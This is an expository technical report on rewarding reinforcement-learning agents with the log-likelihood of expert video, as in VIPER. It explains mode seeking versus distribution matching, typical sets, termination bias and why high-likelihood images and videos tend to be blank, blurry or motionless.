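# Mode seeking versus distribution matching when agents are rewarded for the likelihood of expert video

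## Expert video as a reward: the basic quantities

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to maximize the total reward. Someone has to define that reward, which is hard for some tasks. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, mention driving a car and tying a knot, both of which an expert can demonstrate. Imitation learning therefore starts from demonstrations. The expert may be a person, but in experiments is often another program that has already mastered the task.

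Standard imitation methods need a record of the expert's actions as well as the situations in which the expert took them. Video lacks the actions. For example, it shows a robot arm swinging but not the torques in its joints. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) survey the methods that work without actions. One advantage they see is that the demonstrator and the learner no longer need the same motors, so a slow robot can learn something from a fast one. In the usual setting, which *TimeRewarder* (2025) describes, the agent has a set of expert videos and an environment to practise in, and its reward has to be derived from the videos.

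### How VIPER turns video into reward

One direct way to get it is VIPER (short for Video Prediction Rewards), which Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. They first train a generative model on expert clips to predict each frame from the frames before it, and then freeze it. This is the expert model, p. The agent then acts in its environment, each action leads to a new frame, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that p gave to that frame:

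reward = ln p(next frame | recent frames)

The reward is higher for frames that fit what the expert would have done next. The agent never sees the expert's actions or the task reward, which is the environment's own measure of success. Escontrela and colleagues' code trains the policy with DreamerV3, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, but the method does not require that algorithm or the particular video model.

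The logarithm has a practical use. The probability of a whole video is a product: the probability of the first frame, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. So the rewards of an episode, added up, equal the log-probability of the agent's whole video, apart from the first frame, which the agent does not control. (Most reinforcement learning algorithms also discount later rewards slightly. The formulas for whole videos ignore this.)

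VIPER's video model gives a frame a probability by predicting the codes that represent it, rather than its pixels. The model follows *VideoGPT* (2021), which adapted two kinds of image model to video. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes VideoGPT's two training stages. In the first, an encoder network compresses a clip into a coarser grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook of, for example, 1,024 entries, while a decoder learns to rebuild the clip from those entries. This turns the clip into a sequence of whole numbers, or codes. In the second stage, a transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict each code from the earlier ones. VIPER's code uses a VQ-GAN as the compressor, which is related to VideoGPT's but works on still images, so each frame has its own block of codes.

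The log-probability of a frame is then the sum of the log-probabilities of its codes. Suppose a frame is encoded as an 8 × 8 grid of codes. If the transformer assigns each of the frame's codes a probability of 0.9, the reward is 64 × ln 0.9, or about −6.7. At a probability of 0.5 per code, it is about −44. Because probabilities can't exceed 1, the reward is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when p gives the frame a probability of 1. Every code has equal weight, whether it represents the agent's leg or a patch of floor. Differences between frames that are too small to change any code don't affect the reward.

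The formula uses only "recent frames" as a compromise to limit computation. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, still use the same reward in XIPER, an extension of VIPER to experts that look different from the agent. They note that the likelihood of an entire video takes a lot of computation, and they limit the model's context to the previous 16 frames. With 64 codes per frame, that is 1,024 codes, whereas an episode of 1,000 frames would have 64,000, and a standard transformer compares each code with all the earlier ones. Because of this limit, an agent that has circled the same spot for a minute and one that has just arrived there earn the same reward for the same next frame, as long as their last 16 frames match. The sum of the rewards is still a log-probability, but under a model that predicts each frame from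 at most the 16 before it.

The expert model p is estimated from a sample of expert video, so it can be inaccurate, especially on frames unlike any in the sample. Yang and colleagues, for example, collected 50 expert episodes per task from agents already trained with reinforcement learning. The definitions below leave out the exploration bonus that VIPER and XIPER both add to the log-likelihood reward.

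### Entropy, cross-entropy and the two divergences

The agent's policy and the chance events in its environment together produce a distribution over videos, q. The central question is how q compares with p, and an example with two outcomes is enough to define the quantities used to compare them. Suppose an expert has to get past a table, and passes it on the left 90% of the time and on the right 10% of the time. Suppose also that p has learned these frequencies exactly, so p(left) = 0.9 and p(right) = 0.1. For now, the agent chooses each side with equal probability, so q(left) = q(right) = 0.5.

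Entropy is the average of minus log-probability under a distribution, and it measures how spread out the distribution is:

H(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x)

The sum runs over all outcomes x. The coin-tossing agent has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.693. The expert model is more predictable, so its entropy is lower, at 0.325. An agent that always went left would have an entropy of zero.

Cross-entropy takes its samples from one distribution and its log-probabilities from the other:

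H(q, p) = −Σ q(x) ln p(x)

Here the agent acts and the expert model scores its actions, as in VIPER. The negative log-likelihood is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, for going left and −ln 0.1, or 2.303, for going right. An agent that goes each way half the time averages 1.204, so its expected total log-likelihood reward is −1.204.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so there are two of them:

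reverse KL: KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)]

forward KL: KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

For the coin-tossing agent the reverse KL is 0.511 and the forward KL is 0.368. The gap can be far wider. Let the agent always go left. The reverse KL is then only 0.105, because the agent does nothing that the expert model finds improbable. The forward KL is infinite, because the expert sometimes goes right and the agent never does. Now exchange the roles, with an expert who always goes left and an agent who strays to the right once in ten times, and the two figures change places. Reverse KL penalizes the agent for doing what the expert model finds improbable, forward KL for rarely doing what the expert does. (Osa and colleagues use the letters the other way round, with q for the expert and p for the learner, which is worth knowing before comparing formulas.)

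Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives an identity that the rest of the argument relies on:

KL(q||p) = H(q, p) − H(q)

In words, reverse KL is cross-entropy minus the agent's entropy. The coin-tosser's numbers agree: 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511.

All of this applies to whole videos, but much of the imitation literature compares something coarser, the occupancy measure: how often a policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, explain it as the frequencies one would count after running the policy infinitely many times. Burnwal and colleagues give the discounted formula,

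occupancy of s = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t × (probability of being in state s at step t)

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes early steps count for more. Take a robot with two states, standing and walking. One policy switches between them at every step. Another stands for the first half of the episode and walks for the second. Without discounting, both have an occupancy of one half for each state, though nobody would confuse their videos. Counting pairs of successive states tells them apart, since the second robot changes state only once. So "matching the expert" can mean at least two things, and the version with states alone asks for less.

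The agent also cannot choose its occupancy freely, because it controls only its actions and the environment determines which frames follow. As Burnwal and colleagues explain, the visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the transitions into it, and every set of state-action frequencies that meets this condition belongs to exactly one policy.

### The mode and the typical set

The mode of a distribution is its single most probable outcome. When a distribution has several separate peaks, people also call each one a mode. For one passage round the table, the mode is "left", which is also what the expert usually does, but over many passages the mode can differ from the expert's usual behavior.

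Suppose the expert passes the table 100 times, choosing independently each time, and we treat the whole record as one outcome. The most probable record is 100 lefts in a row, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular record with exactly ten rights is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such records, and together they account for 13% of the probability. Someone watching the expert would therefore be surprised to see no right turns, even though that is the most probable single record.

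Information theory captures this with the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the standard definition. A sequence of N outcomes is typical if its average of minus log-probability per outcome lies within a small tolerance ε of the entropy:

H(p) − ε ≤ −(1/N) ln p(x₁, …, x_N) ≤ H(p) + ε

A theorem then guarantees that, for N large enough, the typical set holds more than 1 − ε of the probability. In the table example, the entropy is 0.325 per passage. With ε set to 0.066, a record of 100 passages is typical if the expert goes right between 7 and 13 times, and about 76% of records are typical. For 1,000 passages, the range is 70 to 130 times, and more than 99% of records fall within it. The all-left record averages 0.105 per passage at any length, so it is never in the typical set.

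The mode falls outside the typical set when behavior is partly random, some choices are likelier than others, and the randomness accumulates over many steps. The mode would be typical if the expert tossed a fair coin, because every record would be equally probable, or if the expert never varied, because there would be only one record. Video has many steps. Its frames also depend on one another, unlike the passages in the example, but versions of the theorem cover many sequences of that kind.

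A record of 100 lefts is typical of the expert in the everyday sense, because the expert usually goes left, but in the technical sense it is about as untypical as a probable record can be. The technical sense depends only on a record's probability, so ninety lefts followed by ten rights is a typical record, even though it looks staged. From here on, this report uses "typical" only in the technical sense and "usual" for the everyday one.

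### Two readings of "demonstration likelihood"

An agent that "maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations" could be doing either of two quite different things.

Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains the agent's policy π to give high probability to the actions the expert took in the situations the expert was in. Ghasemipour and colleagues write its objective as the average of −ln π(action | state) over the expert's states and actions. Up to a constant that the agent cannot influence, this is the forward KL from the expert's choices to the agent's. If both act in the same environment, it is also the forward KL between their whole trajectories of states and actions, because the environment's probabilities appear on both sides of the ratio and cancel. The agent does not need to act during this training. As a result, Burnwal and colleagues point out, one wrong move can take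 the policy to a situation that no demonstration covers, where its training gives it little guidance.

Alternatively, the agent can make its own video probable under the expert model, which is what VIPER rewards. The average is now over the agent's behavior, so the agent has to act, and situations the expert never met still get a score, though it may not be trustworthy. The reverse KL also averages over the agent's behavior, but by the identity above it includes the agent's entropy, which the log-likelihood reward does not.

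In the table example, ten recorded passages, nine left and one right, have a log-likelihood of 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.9 under the coin-tossing agent. Ten passages by that agent have a total log-likelihood of −12.0 on average under the expert model. These are different functions of the agent's policy, so the policy that maximizes one may not maximize the other.

The two are especially easy to confuse in VIPER, which uses both in turn with the same expression, ln p. Training the video model changes p to make the expert's fixed clips probable. Then p is frozen and the agent's video changes. The first stage is ordinary maximum likelihood, whose properties are well understood, but the second stage does not necessarily share them.

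An imitator could have one of four aims. It could seek the mode and always pass the table on the left. It could match the distribution and go right one time in ten, as the expert does. It could cover the distribution by making sure that both routes turn up, even if a clumsy policy then sometimes clips the table, which the expert never does. Or, if the goal was to cross the room quickly, it could take a route outside the distribution, such as ducking under the table, which appears in none of the clips and has almost no probability under p.

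## What is optimal when log-likelihood is the only reward

Of the four aims, the log-likelihood reward on its own favors seeking the mode, and the proof is short. Suppose the agent has full control, so that it can produce any video it likes and choose q freely. Its expected total reward is

J(q) = Σ q(x) ln p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible videos x. Because p is frozen, each ln p(x) is a fixed number. J is a weighted average of these numbers, with q(x) as the weights, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. It gets that high only if all the weight is on the video with the highest ln p. So the optimal agent produces the single most probable video every time. (If several videos tie for first place, any mixture of them is equally good, but the reward gives no reason to mix.)

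The formula is linear in q, so a mixture of behaviors earns the weighted average of their rewards. In the table example, if a is the fraction of passages on the left, the expected reward is a ln 0.9 + (1 − a) ln 0.1, or −2.303 + 2.197a, which rises linearly to −0.105 at a = 1. An agent that copied the expert's 90% exactly would earn −0.325. In general, a perfect copy of the expert earns −H(p), which is below the maximum unless all the expert's videos are equally probable.

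In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) reach the same conclusion about the states an agent visits: maximizing the expected log-probability under a target distribution converges to its mode. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) similarly show, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, that if a language model is trained only to maximize the expected reward of its text, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. This collapse follows from the objective itself, so neither perfect exploration nor a reward that perfectly captures human preferences would prevent it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to the objective, and adds that the usual KL penalties only counteract this pressure and need careful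 tuning.

### Random environments and limited control

A real agent controls only its actions, so it cannot produce most videos, but it still has no reason to vary its behavior. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the geometry for environments with finitely many states and actions. The occupancy measures that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. For any fixed reward, the expected return is a linear function on this solid, so it is highest at a corner. For VIPER, the state has to include the recent frames because the reward depends on them.

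A deterministic policy can still produce varied video if the environment is random, and then the optimum need not aim for the mode. Suppose the agent and the expert act in the same environment, p is accurate, and each video reveals which action led to it. For a single decision, the expected reward of an action is then

ln(probability that the expert takes it) − (entropy of what follows it)

The second term penalizes actions with unpredictable results, even when the expert nearly always takes them. Say the expert kicks a ball in 95% of episodes and leaves it alone in the rest. Half the kicks go into the goal, and the others end in one of 1,000 other places with equal probability. The most probable video, at 0.475, is a kick that scores, and an agent with full control would produce it every time. But suppose the agent controls only whether to kick. Kicking earns −4.2 on average, because the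 entropy of where the ball goes is 4.15. Leaving the ball alone earns ln 0.05, or −3.0, so the optimal agent never kicks.

Rare accidents can also greatly lower the average log-likelihood, because ln p has no lower limit. A 1% risk of a video with probability 10^−300 lowers the average by 6.9, as much as always accepting a video a thousand times less probable. A safe route that the expert seldom takes can therefore have a higher expected reward than a risky attempt at the mode.

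This analysis describes the optimal policy, but training may stop well short of it. When Yang and colleagues trained agents without the exploration bonus, performance improved on some tasks and dropped sharply on others.

### A thousand coin flips

Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the difference between the mode and usual behavior with a biased coin. Suppose the expert flips the coin 1,000 times, with a 0.6 probability of heads each time, and the agent can choose each result. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads. It is (0.6/0.4)^400, or about 2^234, times as likely as any one sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails. Yet its probability is only 0.6^1000, or about 10^−222, and about 95% of the expert's sequences have between 570 and 630 heads.

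The agent's rewards rank these the other way. All heads earns 1,000 ln 0.6 = −511, and a sequence with 600 heads earns −673. Replacing a tail with a head adds ln 1.5, or 0.405, whether the sequence has 200 heads or 900, so the agent gains as much by going from 60% heads to 70%, away from the expert's frequency, as by going from 50% to 60%. The mode's advantage over a faithful copy grows by 0.162 per flip.

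### An expert who waits

A sequence of all heads still recognizably exaggerates what the expert does. But when a task has a beginning and an end, the most probable video may not show the task at all.

In a hypothetical task, an expert waits before acting. In each frame of waiting, it starts to move with probability 0.05. After the starting frame, it moves for 20 frames, which differ from episode to episode, and the most likely version of each has probability 0.3. The expert then always holds its final pose. Episodes last 100 frames, and p matches the expert's distribution exactly.

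An agent that never moves earns 100 ln 0.95 = −5.1. An agent that completes the task earns at most ln 0.05 + 20 ln 0.3 = −27.1, by starting in the first frame and then making the most likely movement every time. So the motionless video is over three billion times more probable than any video of the finished task. But the expert stays still throughout in only 0.6% of episodes and finishes the task in about 98%, because there is only one way to stay still, while the probability of moving is spread over a huge number of slightly different movements.

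Even if the expert normally started at once and froze for the whole episode only one time in ten billion, the frozen video would still be the mode, because the most probable video with movement has a probability of only 0.3^20, or about 3.5 × 10^−11. A trained network's estimate of the frozen video's probability can easily be off by one in ten billion.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, make this argument about text. They imagine training data in which one of ten bad outputs sometimes replaces a good one. For a sentence with 20 equally good translations, a bad output becomes the mode only if this happens more than a third of the time. For a scientific abstract that could be written in 2^100 equally good ways, a rate of about 8 × 10^−30 is enough. Even a model that learned these frequencies perfectly would have the same bad mode. By the same argument, the mode leaves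 out whatever varies most, which may be good performance of the task or may be mistakes. If each word of a good 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error, a typical story has about ten errors, but the most probable one has none.

In the waiting example, longer episodes can make it optimal to do the task. Each motionless frame has a reward of −0.051, while each frame after the task is finished has a reward of 0, so starting at once is better from 528 frames on. This depends on the task having an end and on the agent not discounting later rewards. If the expert runs for the whole episode, with a reward of −1.2 per frame, standing still is better at any length. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still forever gives a total reward of −5.1, compared with −24.7 for starting at once.

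A short context window further reduces the penalty for waiting. Suppose a different expert always waits exactly 30 frames, then makes the same movements as before, starting in the 31st. A model that sees the whole video gives almost no probability to a motionless 31st frame, so the optimal agent moves on time and earns 20 ln 0.3 = −24.1. If the model instead sees only the previous 16 frames, as in Yang and colleagues' work, the optimal agent never moves. In the expert's clips, 16 motionless frames precede 15 different frames of each episode, the 17th to the 31st. The expert is still motionless in 14 of those and starts moving in the last. The model therefore predicts another motionless frame with probability 14/15, however long the agent has already waited. Standing still for all 100 frames now earns −5.8, while the best completed task earns −26.8.

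*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a similar failure, an "inertia problem" in which the trained controller stops the car and never starts moving again. It finds that the problem becomes more prominent with more training data. Behavior cloning trains the controller to make the expert's actions probable, rather than rewarding the agent for producing probable video, so this result doesn't test the argument above. But the two situations share an ambiguity, because a car that is stationary in one frame is usually stationary in the next, and a single frame doesn't show how long it has been stopped.

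### Episodes that can end early

So far every episode has had a fixed length. Many environments instead end the episode when, for example, a robot falls over or reaches its goal, and then the sign of the reward matters. Log-probabilities of discrete codes are never positive, so each further frame lowers the agent's total reward or, at best, leaves it unchanged, and the total stops changing once the episode ends.

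For the expert that runs for 1,000 frames, even the most probable running has a total reward of −1,204. Suppose the agent could end the episode by falling over in the first frame, and this frame were so strange that the model gave each of its 64 codes a probability of one in a million. The total reward would then be −884, so the agent would do better to fall over immediately than to run as the expert does.

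Researchers know this problem from adversarial imitation, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's, and the agent is rewarded for behavior the discriminator classifies as the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out that common implementations assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends, often implicitly. If D is the discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert, the reward ln D is always negative and encourages the agent to end the episode early. The alternative −ln(1 − D) is always positive and encourages the agent to prolong it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two effects termination bias and survival bias.

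Either bias can outweigh the incentive to imitate the expert. In an example by Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes through two states to a goal, which ends the episode. With the positive reward and their values for a well-trained discriminator, an agent that goes back to the start once before finishing earns about 37% more than the expert. They also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a discriminator that had learned nothing and returned 0.5 for every input. The robot reached about a third of the expert's performance without any demonstrations, because a constant positive reward is enough to teach it not to fall.

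Adding a constant to the log-likelihood reward to make it positive doesn't change the optimal policy when episodes have a fixed length, because every policy's total rises by the same amount. When lengths vary, the agent gets extra reward for each additional frame, which favors longer episodes. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) makes a similar adjustment to a log-probability reward for choosing among four actions. It subtracts the log-probability of a random guess, so the reward is positive whenever the model does better than guessing. The resulting reward is lopsided, since near-certainty about the right action earns about +1.4, while a probability of 0.001 earns −5.5.

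Go back to the first waiting expert, and suppose that finishing the task now ends the episode after 21 frames. The agent can also end it in the first frame by leaving the arena, which p gives a probability of 0.01. The total rewards are:

| Constant added per frame | Leave at once (1 frame) | Finish the task (21 frames) | Never move (100 frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | −27.1 | −5.1 |
| 0.1 | −4.5 | −25.0 | 4.9 |
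| 2 | −2.6 | 14.9 | 194.9 |

Without a constant, leaving is optimal. Adding a constant of 0.1 makes standing still optimal. No constant makes finishing the task optimal, because it would have to be above 1.12 for finishing to beat leaving and below −0.28 for finishing to beat standing still.

For a video model with 64 codes per frame and 1,024 codebook entries, the random-guess correction would add 444 to the reward for every frame. The reward would then be 437 for a frame whose codes each have probability 0.9 and 399 for one whose codes each have probability 0.5, so staying in the episode for another frame would add about ten times the difference between them. Models that assign densities to continuous pixel values have a related problem, because rescaling the pixels adds a constant to every log-density and can change its sign. *Diffusion Reward* (2023) replaces the likelihood with an entropy-based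 reward, which it standardizes because the scale varies widely between tasks. Standardizing normally means subtracting an average as well as rescaling, and the subtraction is safe only if the agent can't change the length of the episode. *Diffusion Reward* also adds the environment's own task reward, which gives the agent a separate reason to finish.

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by treating "the episode is over" as a state with its own learned reward. For a video model, one could add blank frames to the end of the expert's clips and train p on the padded clips. The penalty for ending early would then be mostly the negative log-probability of the first blank frame, since the later ones are easy to predict. This makes the total reward a proper log-probability again, but the mode may still be an episode that ends too soon.

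Language models show how that can happen, because they already predict when a text ends. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched exhaustively for a translation model's most probable output, its mode, and found that it was empty for more than half the sentences. Yoshida and colleagues found that the mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model. They also tested a translation model, where the empty output became less probable as inputs got longer but was more often the mode, because the number of good translations grew faster than the probability of the empty one fell.

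A simpler precaution is to fix the episode length. The documentation for the imitation-learning library `imitation` recommends this for all evaluations, and by default the library blocks training on variable-length episodes for several of its algorithms. According to the documentation, an algorithm can succeed in two popular test tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a mountain, by learning only the sign of the reward. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two test tasks that expose such an algorithm. They are identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other, so a built-in preference for long or short episodes helps in one and hurts in the other.

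Fixing the length helped with text too. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a given length, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant, as long as the length allowed a full sentence. But when LLaMA-7B's mode wasn't empty, it often just repeated the prompt. Fixing the length doesn't prevent that repetition or get the waiting agent to move.

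## What the most probable images and videos look like

The experts in these examples had made-up probabilities. With a trained model, researchers can search for the images and videos that it scores highest. These are often blank, blurry or motionless, and plainer than anything in the training data.

### Blank, blurry and cartoon-like images

Nalisnick and colleagues start with a model simple enough to work out by hand. It adds independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value of a uniformly gray image. The density is highest at the gray image, but no sample looks gray, because every value gets its own noise. With d values, samples lie at a distance of about σ√d from the gray image. A color image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so this distance is about 55σ, and nearly all samples fall between 53σ and 58σ. The density at the gray image is about e^1536 times higher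 than at a sample, but the volume around 55σ is so much larger that nearly all samples come from there. The coin flips worked the same way, with the number of sequences in place of volume.

Neural networks show the same pattern. According to Escontrela and colleagues, the most likely image under a model of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) is often just the background, although every image in the dataset has a digit. Nalisnick and colleagues report that the all-black image had the highest density of any image tested under a model of small clothing pictures, yet nobody had seen the model generate one. Another model, trained on photographs of things such as frogs, ships and trucks, gives higher density to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images, but it doesn't generate house numbers.

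Those tests only cover images someone thought to try. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) instead steers the generator toward high density. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The usual random sampler also adds a little randomness at each step, so one half-finished image can turn into many different final images. Karczewski and colleagues sample as usual down to a chosen noise level, then keep only the deterministic part of each step.

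If the data were Gaussian, this would lead almost exactly to the most probable image that the half-finished one could become, but for real images it is an approximation. Karczewski and colleagues also derive an equation that follows the mode exactly under certain conditions, but it requires third derivatives of the log-density, which take too much computation. The approximation still finds images with very high density. On a model of small photographs, the team compared its output with 512 ordinary samples at several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood.

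The generated image depends on how much noise remains when sampling stops being random. If the image is still mostly noise, the result tends to be blank. At moderate noise levels it looks like a cartoon, even though the training data contained no cartoons, and at low noise levels it looks like a blurry photograph.

They then tested blur on 192 photographs of faces at each of seven levels, including no blur. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, the correlation between the model's log-likelihood and the amount of information in the image, measured by its size as a PNG file, was 97%. (Mixing sharp images with extremely blurred ones probably helps make the correlation this high.) PNG files are smaller when pixels are easier to predict from their neighbors. A model of photographs also learns that neighboring pixels usually match,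 so every detail it can't predict lowers the likelihood. An image without details avoids this penalty, much as the motionless video did for the expert who waits.

The bias toward plain images also appears in models that aren't trained to maximize likelihood. In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) studied generative adversarial networks, image generators trained against a discriminator, as agents are in adversarial imitation. These networks don't provide a likelihood, so Friedman and Weiss estimated one by assuming slight Gaussian noise on the output. A network trained only on herons gave higher likelihood to single-color images than to photographs of herons. Among the heron photographs, those with large flat areas and low contrast had higher likelihood.

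### Agents that stop moving

In video, the equivalent of a flat image is a scene where nothing moves. Escontrela and colleagues saw this in RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. At the full frame rate, their video model gave high likelihoods to stationary trajectories, and the agents they trained with it rarely moved or touched anything. They got better results by keeping only every fourth frame, both when training the model and when computing the reward. They tentatively suggest that adjacent frames show very little movement because the simulation runs at a high control frequency and the arm accelerates slowly at the start of each demonstration.

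That would make "the next frame looks like this one" a good prediction even while the expert is moving. Keeping only every fourth frame increases the movement between frames. It could also help because the same number of context frames covers four times as much time, and because the agent has to match the model's predictions in detail on only a quarter as many moving frames. The observation doesn't show which of these effects mattered most.

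A common check on such a reward, comparing expert videos with random behavior, would miss the problem. Escontrela and colleagues found that expert videos received clearly higher rewards than random behavior, but random behavior is easy to beat. A better test would compare the expert with an arm that does nothing.

Escontrela and colleagues saw agents freeze again when they replaced the video model with BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), a network that makes a single prediction of what comes next instead of assigning probabilities. It predicts a frame's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the frame, and the reward is higher the closer the actual embedding is to the prediction. The agents often ended up in a stationary pose, which earned a high reward. The researchers point out that the network is deterministic, so it can't represent several possible futures, and that its predictions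 are accurate only a few steps ahead.

An agent scored against a single prediction can do best by staying still, even when the expert always moves. Suppose an arm at position 0 moves to −1 in half the expert's clips and to +1 in the other half. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0. An agent that moves to either side, as the expert does, then has an error of 1, while an agent that stays still has an error of 0. A model that assigned probabilities could give each movement a probability of one half and staying still a probability of zero.

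Escontrela and colleagues also consider a model with no context, which scores each frame on its own. They expect this to produce stationary behavior on many tasks, because the agent can find the highest-scoring frame it can reach and stay there. In their experiments, longer contexts improved performance, with diminishing returns.

### Which scores favor stillness

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether prediction-based scores favor still video. Both use V-JEPA 2, which, like BYOL, predicts embeddings rather than pixels.

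*PAVXploreRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trains a video generator to show what a robot's actions will lead to. A version of V-JEPA 2 adapted to robots predicts the embeddings of future frames from the starting frame and the actions, and part of the generator's reward depends on how closely its video matches this prediction. Wang and colleagues found that this reward favors static videos of high visual quality, so they added a penalty for videos that resemble V-JEPA 2's prediction for a robot that does nothing.

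The penalty weight was chosen by scoring 12 versions of each clip, including the real one, slowed-down ones and a frozen one that repeated the first frame. Without the penalty, the real clip never came first and consistently scored below the frozen one. With a weight of 0.8, the real clip came first in 82% of cases, but with a weight of 1 this fell to 67%.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) found the opposite in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They split 192 videos of simulated objects interacting, such as collisions and falling dominoes, into 16-frame windows. They compared each window with three frozen versions, which repeated its first, middle or last frame throughout. The frozen versions had higher prediction error on average. In the average video, about 84% of the original windows had an error no higher than the mean of their frozen versions. An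 agent rewarded for low error on this measure would usually have received less reward by freezing.

But this measure isn't a real forecast, because the encoder processes all 16 frames, including those the model has to predict, before the prediction is made. A VIPER-style reward has to score the next frame from earlier frames only. Hristov and colleagues also tested models that do forecast, on a simulated block-pushing task. One of them, DINO-WM, had an average error of 0.219 when the scene moved and 0.062 when it was static, even though it was given the correct action. JEPA-WM showed the same pattern.

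Another of their tests shows that stopping can be hard to predict. V-JEPA 2 received the first quarter of a clip in which a ball falls toward a platform. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether the platform was solid or had a gap under the ball.

Prediction-based scores favor stillness only in some cases. A score for single frames favors it most directly, because it doesn't depend on change between frames. A distance to a single prediction favors it when the average of the possible futures is close to the present frame. A likelihood favors it when the frames in its context look the same and the expert's next frame usually looked the same too, which is more common with short contexts and high frame rates. A sudden stop after steady motion can get a low score, but an agent that never starts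 moving avoids that penalty.

Escontrela and colleagues list VIPER's preference for predictable outcomes among its limitations. This preference kept the agent in the earlier example from kicking the ball. A still scene is often predictable, but so is any movement that always looks the same.

### The mode depends on the encoding

For continuous data such as the noisy gray images, a model gives each image a density, which is probability per unit of volume. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the density and can move its peak. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) gives the example of a quantity x that follows an exponential distribution with rate 1. Its density is e^(−x), which is highest at x = 0. If the same quantity is recorded as y = e^(−x), every value of y between 0 and 1 has the same density, so the mode disappears even though the process has not changed.

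The most probable frame can depend on how a file stores brightness. Suppose a pixel's brightness b is equally likely to take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the file stores s = √b, the density of s is 2s, which is highest at white. If it stores b² instead, the density is highest at black. With many independent pixels of this kind, the most probable frame for the same footage would be all white in the first format and all black in the second.

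Distribution matching doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. A reversible change of coordinates multiplies the densities of p and q by the same factor at each point, so the ratio p/q and both KL divergences stay the same. The expected log-likelihood contains only p, so the factor remains and can favor some behaviors over others.

The blurry images probably don't result only from the choice of pixel values as coordinates, because Karczewski and colleagues found a similar effect in diffusion models that work on compressed representations of images.

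VIPER assigns probabilities to discrete codes, so stretching a scale doesn't change which video is most probable. But the mode still depends on which frames share a code. Suppose an expert stands still in 40% of clips and waves in 60%. If a coarse encoding gives all waves the same codes, the most probable video shows a wave. If a finer encoding distinguishes ten equally common ways of waving, each has a probability of 6%, and the most probable video shows the expert standing still.

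A coarse encoding may leave out something important. Escontrela and colleagues mention that small codes can fail to represent the ball in the video game Breakout. A reward computed from such codes can't reflect whether the agent hits the ball.

### Rewarding typical videos

If the most probable video is so unlike what the expert does, one obvious repair is to reward the agent for typical videos instead. For a whole video x, the reward could be

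reward = −| −ln p(x) − H(p) |

This is zero when the video's negative log-probability equals the expert model's entropy, and negative otherwise. It penalizes a video equally for being too probable or too improbable. With the biased coin, the optimal result would now be 600 heads out of 1,000, rather than 1,000. A motionless video would also lose its advantage wherever it is far more probable than the expert's average video.

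Nalisnick and colleagues use this distance to detect images that don't belong to a model's training distribution, rather than as a reward. They can't calculate the entropy of a neural network's distribution exactly, so they estimate it as the average of −ln p over the training data. This works much better than averaging over the model's own samples. They use held-out data to decide how large a distance to accept.

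The choice of entropy estimate matters because a model's samples and its training data can have quite different likelihoods. When Friedman and Weiss estimated the entropy from generated images, the real training images fell outside the typical set of every adversarial network they tested. If a model of expert video had the same flaw, a typicality reward based on the model's samples would penalize the expert's own behavior.

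Theis objects that even with a perfect model, typical sets contain unrealistic items as well as realistic ones. For a fair coin, the typical set includes a run of all heads. In the Gaussian example, typicality constrains only the distance from the gray image, so any picture would count as typical if its contrast were adjusted to give the right distance, even though it would not look like noise. Theis concludes that typicality may be necessary for realism but is not sufficient.

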